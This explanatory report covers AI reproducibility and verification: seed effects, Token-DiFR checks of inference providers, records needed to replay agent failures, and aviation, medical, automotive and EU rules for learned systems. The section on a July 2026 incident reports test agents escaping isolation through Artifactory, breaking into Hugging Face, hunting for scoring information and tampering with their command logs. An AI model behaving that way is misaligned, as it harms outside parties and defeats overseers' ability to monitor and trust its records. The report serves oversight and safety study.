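Accuracy on ordinary photographs was nearly the same in every run, but ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones. Two ResNet-50 models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs still typically gave different answers for 16 per cent of them, and for 51 per cent of the photographs in ObjectNet.

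The researchers also trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed more in performance on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and the smaller number of these photographs did not easily explain the extra variation. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT learned to rate how similar two sentences were. Their ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. However, the correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. How strongly a model relied on the stereotype depended partly on its seed.

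These models are old and small, so the figures don't apply to current systems. But the seed also affected some recent fine-tuning results. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests of insecure code, three models became significantly misaligned with only one of the two seeds, although two seeds are too few to measure the variation. If a developer retrains a model without some suspect examples and a harmful behaviour disappears, the new seed might be the reason. To find out, the developer needs several training runs with the examples and several without. A safety test of one set of weights also doesn't show that a retrained version will behave the same way.

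### Repeating a result on a hosted model

Researchers who use a commercial model over the internet do not have its weights, so they depend on the provider to keep it available. Cunha and Macedo named the exact version of GPT-5 they tested, 2025-08-07, and published their scripts and raw data. Readers can still check their analysis after OpenAI retires that version, but they won't be able to collect new answers from it. A researcher could test a successor, but a different result might mean either that the original finding was a fluke or that the new model behaves differently.

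Even when a researcher names the same model version, other things that affect the answers can change. The provider may change a setting's default value, as Anthropic did with top-p, or stop accepting a setting. A researcher whose original experiment used temperature 0 can't repeat it exactly on a model that ignores or rejects that setting.

A fault in the provider's software can also change the results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The results of any experiment run on the affected service during those weeks partly reflect the bug.

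Companies that offer the same open model weights may still give different results. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that served the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that a provider could make to save money without customers noticing. The provider could use a smaller model at busy times, store the weights in a less precise number format, have the model reason less or reuse an answer to a similar request. The list does not show how often providers make these changes.

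### Checking which model a provider ran

A customer who runs their own copy of an open model may get an answer that differs from the provider's. The provider may have used another model, or it may have drawn different random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, largely rules out the second explanation by having the customer and the provider use the same seed.

Many programs for running language models sample by adding random noise to the logits. If u is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the software computes

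$$z_i = u_i + T g_i, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln r_i)$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest z. This procedure, the Gumbel-Max trick, gives each token exactly the probability that the softmax formula assigns to it. The seed determines all the noise, so anyone who has the seed and the logits can work out which token the software should have picked.

To check an answer, the customer runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. At each position, the customer works out which token the trusted copy would have chosen and calculates the gap

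$$\delta = z_{\text{trusted copy's token}} - z_{\text{provider's token}}$$

The gap is zero if the tokens match. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and the noise values are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 1.8, 1.9 and 0.3, so the trusted copy picks the second token. If the provider picked the first, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain, but a gap of 1.6 for the third token would be much harder to explain.

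More than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Because rounding causes occasional mismatches, the customer averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range for honest runs on different hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models by deliberately introducing faults. The table shows how well it separated faulty from honest answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The honest answers came from two types of GPU. The researchers scored the method only at settings that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest samples. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

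| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The method detected 4-bit weights reliably within a few hundred tokens, but it could not detect the small temperature change even with 10,000. When the customer's hardware and software matched the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault tested. The error rates also depend on what counts as honest. Another software package ran the same Qwen model correctly, but its numerical differences were about as large as those from 8-bit storage, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. A customer who accepts that package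 would have to tolerate 8-bit storage too.

A simpler check, which needs no shared seed, measures how probable the provider's tokens are under the trusted copy. It detected the change of temperature, but a provider could pass this check by running a cheaper version of the model and adjusting the temperature until the average probability looked right. Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper versions in a test with such adjustments.

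At temperature 0 there is no noise, so nobody needs to share a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference, so the result is not evidence that they cheated. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0.

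Token-DiFR needs a copy of the weights, so customers can't use it to check closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the owner publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. When someone audits an answer, the server proves mathematically how far its logits were from those of the committed model at full precision. As in Token-DiFR, small numerical differences are acceptable. FlashProve-Next is similar, with public limits on how much of the computation may fall outside the tolerance and how many tokens may break the sampling rule.

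Other systems prove that a calculation was done exactly. In *Sable* (2026), the checker recomputes the seed and the random values used for sampling, then verifies a proof that the model's arithmetic was correct to the last bit. Such proofs have been slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the computation into parts and proves a sample of them. It also warns that proving a later replay does not prove that the original computation took place, because a provider might have produced the text some other way and run the approved model only when asked for a proof. FlashProve-Next argues that recreating an acceptable record afterwards would cost at least as much as running the model honestly, so a provider couldn't save money by doing it for every answer.

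### What a record must hold for replay

The text, settings and weights are usually enough to check a provider's model, but reconstructing an agent's failure takes more because the agent also responds to notes, tools and the outside world.

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, weights and number format | Another version may assign different probabilities |
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions | The user's message is only part of what the model read |
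| Notes that the software retrieved | The notes may have changed or expired since |
| Temperature, top-p, seed and position in the random sequence | The sampler must draw the same tokens |
| Every tool request and response, in order and with times | A search or web page may now return something else |
| Software versions, hardware and, unless the software is batch-invariant, the rest of the batch | These can change the order of addition |

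Suppose an agent pays an invoice into an old bank account because the supplier's website still lists it. The supplier then corrects the page. An investigator who runs the agent again will see it pay the right account and may conclude that the failure happened by chance. Running the agent with a saved copy of the original page would reveal the real cause.

Recorded tool responses work only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. If a rounding difference leads it to search for something else at the fourth step, the record has no response to that search. The investigator must then either stop or get a response from the live tool or a simulation, in which case the run no longer repeats the original.

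An investigator can avoid this problem by giving the model the recorded history up to the harmful step and sampling that step many times. If the agent chose the wrong account in 12 of 200 attempts, its chance of making that mistake from that point was probably between about 3.5 and 10 per cent. This reproduces the failure within a statistical margin, and the investigator can repeat the test after changing one note or tool response. The failure may be much rarer overall, because the figure doesn't include the chance of the agent reaching that point.

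### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a service they used to install software packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

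Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. From these, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and trace how others built on its work. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, not for its answers.

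To check how complete the records were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands, so that the command that ran was not the one in the log. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Developers should therefore ensure that agents can't alter the logs or the system that supplies them.

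Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them, using about $400,000 of computing credits. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of what the others had done.

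The investigators could not test whether the main model would do the same thing again. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. If OpenAI has kept the weights, a later test may be possible, but an exact replay would also need the messages of 1,200 agents to arrive in the same order. Investigators would have to build a simulation, because a live rerun would mean attacking a real company again and Hugging Face has since cut off the agents' access.

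Parts of the incident recurred. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents repeated the first one's trick for making Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. An investigator with a copy of the vulnerable software could confirm how the trick worked without waiting for an agent to try it. Agents had also used Artifactory to exchange messages in May and June, so the behaviour in July was not isolated. But those earlier cases are not independent evidence of how often new models would behave this way, because OpenAI had trained the July agents while the earlier message board was available, and they may have learned the habit there.

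## What do the rules for safety-critical systems require?

Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit. Nobody can run such a test, so regulators must rely on other evidence as well.

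Safety rules could require a system to give identical outputs for identical inputs, to stay within stated limits, or to come with evidence of how often it fails. The first requirement does not ensure safety, because an autopilot that made the same fatal error whenever it received the same inputs would meet it. It would also rule out an autopilot that chose at random between two safe routes.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

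The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one of an aircraft's many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study by Butler and Finelli, uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A unit that met it would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

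Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will get through a ten-hour flight without one is about 99 per cent, which is far too low for an airliner. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without a failure is one half. A tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a billion more reached one half.

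Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because common faults tend to appear first and later fixes remove ever rarer ones. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show that the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than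 300. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. There is even less reason to assume independence when several runs of one language model vote, since every run uses the same weights.

Testing is much more practical for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure for testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

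### How conventional aircraft software gets approved

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It bases the level of rigour on the worst effect a software failure could have. The table shows the usual numerical targets for large aeroplanes and how much testing each would need if testing were the only evidence.

| Worst effect | Software level | Failures allowed | Clean hours needed | Time with 100 units |
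|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |

Level D covers minor effects, and level E covers software that has no effect on safety.

The numerical targets apply to the aircraft's systems. Engineers use them to calculate how much redundancy they need against worn-out or broken hardware, but DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the software. The standard also gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its reason, that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

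DO-178C requires evidence that engineers built the software carefully, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. The engineers write down what the software must do, trace every piece of code to a requirement, test each requirement, and check whether the tests have exercised the code. At level A, if the code applies the brakes when the wheels are on the ground and the speed is above a limit, the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the decision by itself.

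This evidence doesn't prove that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is only about 92 per cent. The case for conventional software therefore also depends on simple designs, small changes to proven systems, and backups that limit the effect of a fault.

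A learned system lacks much of this evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody writes requirements for a network's individual weights, so engineers can't trace a weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised is also of little use, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Engineers can still check that a finished network runs on time and that the aircraft's computer calculates it correctly, but these checks don't show whether the network has learned the right thing.

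DO-178C has no general objective that the same input must always produce the same output, but its tests compare actual results with expected ones, which is much easier if the software is repeatable. Its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, did require development tools to be deterministic before engineers could qualify them. Software that keeps learning after release is harder to fit into the rules, because engineers must control and re-verify every change to approved software, and a program that changed itself in flight would bypass that process.

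### Aviation's rules for learned systems

Specialists disagree about whether learned systems are random. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", and EUROCAE, the European body that publishes aviation standards, says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable.

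Part of the disagreement comes from treating training and use as the same thing. Training is usually random, but a finished network that recognises runways normally makes no random choices, so it gives the same output for the same image, apart from rounding differences. A language model that samples its words is random in use as well. The aviation documents were mostly written with networks like the runway recogniser in mind.

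The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for applicants. The developer must train the model before release, and the aircraft runs a fixed version. The developer must also test the model on independent data, show that it copes with noise and unusual conditions, and put a numerical limit on how much worse it might do on new inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, these requirements do not rule out random choices in use, but the system would have to meet its targets despite the randomness. If the developer moves the model to different hardware, it must work out which evidence it needs to produce again.

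EASA initially accepts only supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, and excludes levels A and B. Its guidance is not yet a finished regulation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of wider guidance, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a model in a simulator and then freeze it.

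In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will start with learned systems. For example, Collins agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network was acceptable for suggesting cruising altitudes to pilots. Suggesting altitudes is a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision.

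The FAA puts more weight than EASA on statistics. It expects developers to set requirements for a trained model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA is concerned that the joint international standard now in preparation, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, focuses too much on the development process.

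The drafting committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first version of the standard to supervised learning at level C or below, with no learning after release. They describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also call the approach performance-based and refer to "error acceptance", so "correct" must mean that the model meets its performance requirements, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

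The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report, and the working group's page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Developers therefore have a draft but no final standard. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second version.

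### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper. A locked algorithm "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it" and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give a different result afterwards.

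Under the FDA's definition, a "locked" system is deterministic and does not learn. A language model with frozen weights does not learn, but if it samples its answers, the same input can give different results, so it is neither locked nor adaptive. The paper was a proposal and did not ban such systems. The FDA judges a device by the evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective for its purpose, and sets no single maximum failure rate for all devices.

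Since December 2022, US law has provided for predetermined change control plans, which can cover learning after release. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

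The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. It covers both changes people install and changes the software makes automatically, so a device could in principle keep learning. The manufacturer must still be able to specify and test the changes, which would be hard for a system that could learn almost anything from its users.

### Road vehicles

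The established standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A learned system can also be dangerous when nothing has broken, for example if a camera system fails to recognise an overturned lorry because its training data contained none. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found that it lacked strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning.

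ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards and covers AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then present an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document sets no universal failure rate and no general requirement for identical outputs. If a component's answers vary, its developers have to show that the variation doesn't break the vehicle's safety requirements.

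Monitoring continues after release. When cars on the road reveal a weakness, the developer can use the new data to improve the model but must evaluate and approve the new version before installing it. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It is also a provisional document that ISO normally reviews after three years, so its details may change.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people to identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't explicitly require them to include a random seed or the other requests in a batch, which an exact replay would need. Other articles generally require companies to keep the records for at least six months.

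Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A system could comply even if it words its advice differently each time, and might not comply if it repeats the same serious error. The article sets no numerical failure rate.

The act also allows systems to keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations. A change that the developer specified in advance and documented in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not need a new assessment. This is similar to the FDA's change plans.

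These duties do not apply yet. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). Articles 12 and 15 do not apply directly to aircraft and cars. The act instead requires future aviation and vehicle rules to take its standards into account, and EASA's rulemaking partly responds to this requirement.

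### Two systems in one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a product with two learned parts, both with frozen weights. A neural network examines brain scans and flags possible bleeding. A language model reads the results, keeps notes on each patient and suggests follow-up care.

The network uses no sampling, so the manufacturer can make it deterministic by fixing the hardware, software and batch size. If it detects 285 of 300 bleeds in a representative set of scans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate is about 92 to 97 per cent. Regulators and doctors can decide whether this is good enough for a system that assists a radiologist. If the hospital later buys a new scanner, a change plan could let the manufacturer retrain the network on the new images. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least as many bleeds as the current one on a separate test set,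 with no more false alarms, before any hospital receives it. Each version would stay locked until the next one passed.

The language model's notes change after release even though its weights do not. Suppose a patient felt dizzy after one dose of a painkiller but had no trouble with later doses. Memory drift might eventually turn the model's note about this into "cannot take this painkiller". The model would then keep recommending a less effective drug. Greedy decoding wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the note.

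It is unclear whether a new note counts as a change to the device. The manufacturer could argue that a note is only an input, like a blood test result. In that case, the manufacturer should have tested the model with the kinds of notes it will receive in use, including wrong ones. But the model writes the notes, unlike blood test results. If notes count as changes, a plan can't list every note in advance, but it could limit them, for example by letting the model store only direct quotations from the medical record and having a clinician confirm every allergy.

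The FDA's definitions do not answer the question, and the FDA might not review the language model at all. Under US law, some record-keeping software and some software whose advice clinicians can check for themselves are not medical devices.

The AI Act's description of a feedback loop seems to fit the notes well, since the model's outputs become its later inputs. But the provision covers systems that "continue to learn", and lawyers could disagree about whether storing notes is learning. The logs would need to include the notes the model retrieved. Keeping the logs for six months may be too short, because a wrong note about an allergy can cause harm years later.

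A sensible design would send the network's warnings straight to the radiologist, with no way for the language model to delete or delay them. The network's test results would then remain valid however the notes change. If the language model decided which warnings the radiologist sees, those results would no longer describe the product that patients depend on.

### Can statistics replace determinism?

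Even deterministic software fails at random from a user's point of view, which is one argument for statistical evidence. Butler and Finelli note that a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures are unpredictable too. On this view, random sampling adds a second source of variation to a problem that was already statistical. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk numerically.

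British safety practice aims to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is important for showing this. Measurement is possible in at least one useful case but probably not in every case, so a standard is unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does recommend statistical testing, although it states that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way.

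The case against relies mainly on those very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli saw only two choices, to accept less demanding targets or to stop measuring the failure rate by experiment, and liked neither. For learned systems, deciding what to measure is also a problem. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and can't check others at all.

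Two makers of timing-analysis tools disagreed about a similar question on a mailing list in 2015. Broster argued in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that a program with random timing can be acceptable if engineers can calculate its chance of missing a deadline, which may be well below one in a billion per hour. Kästner (2015) replied that engineers should instead choose predictable hardware and prove a maximum running time.

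Broster's argument works when engineers understand the source of the randomness well enough to calculate its effects. Software can calculate the exact probability of each token a language model might choose, but the risk that the resulting advice will harm a patient is harder to calculate because it depends on the patient and on what the model has learned. Testers therefore have to estimate that risk from examples.

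Whether testing can provide enough evidence therefore depends on how low the failure rate must be. At level C, 100 units could complete the necessary hours in about four months, if testers can recognise every failure and the test conditions match real use. At level A, they would need thousands of years. The draft aviation standard stops at level C, although the committee says this is out of caution about a new technology.

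Learning after release weakens statistical evidence more than random sampling does, because earlier test results may not apply to the changed system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about repairs to ordinary software. There is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and they saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A system that rewrites its notes every day would never run unchanged for that long.
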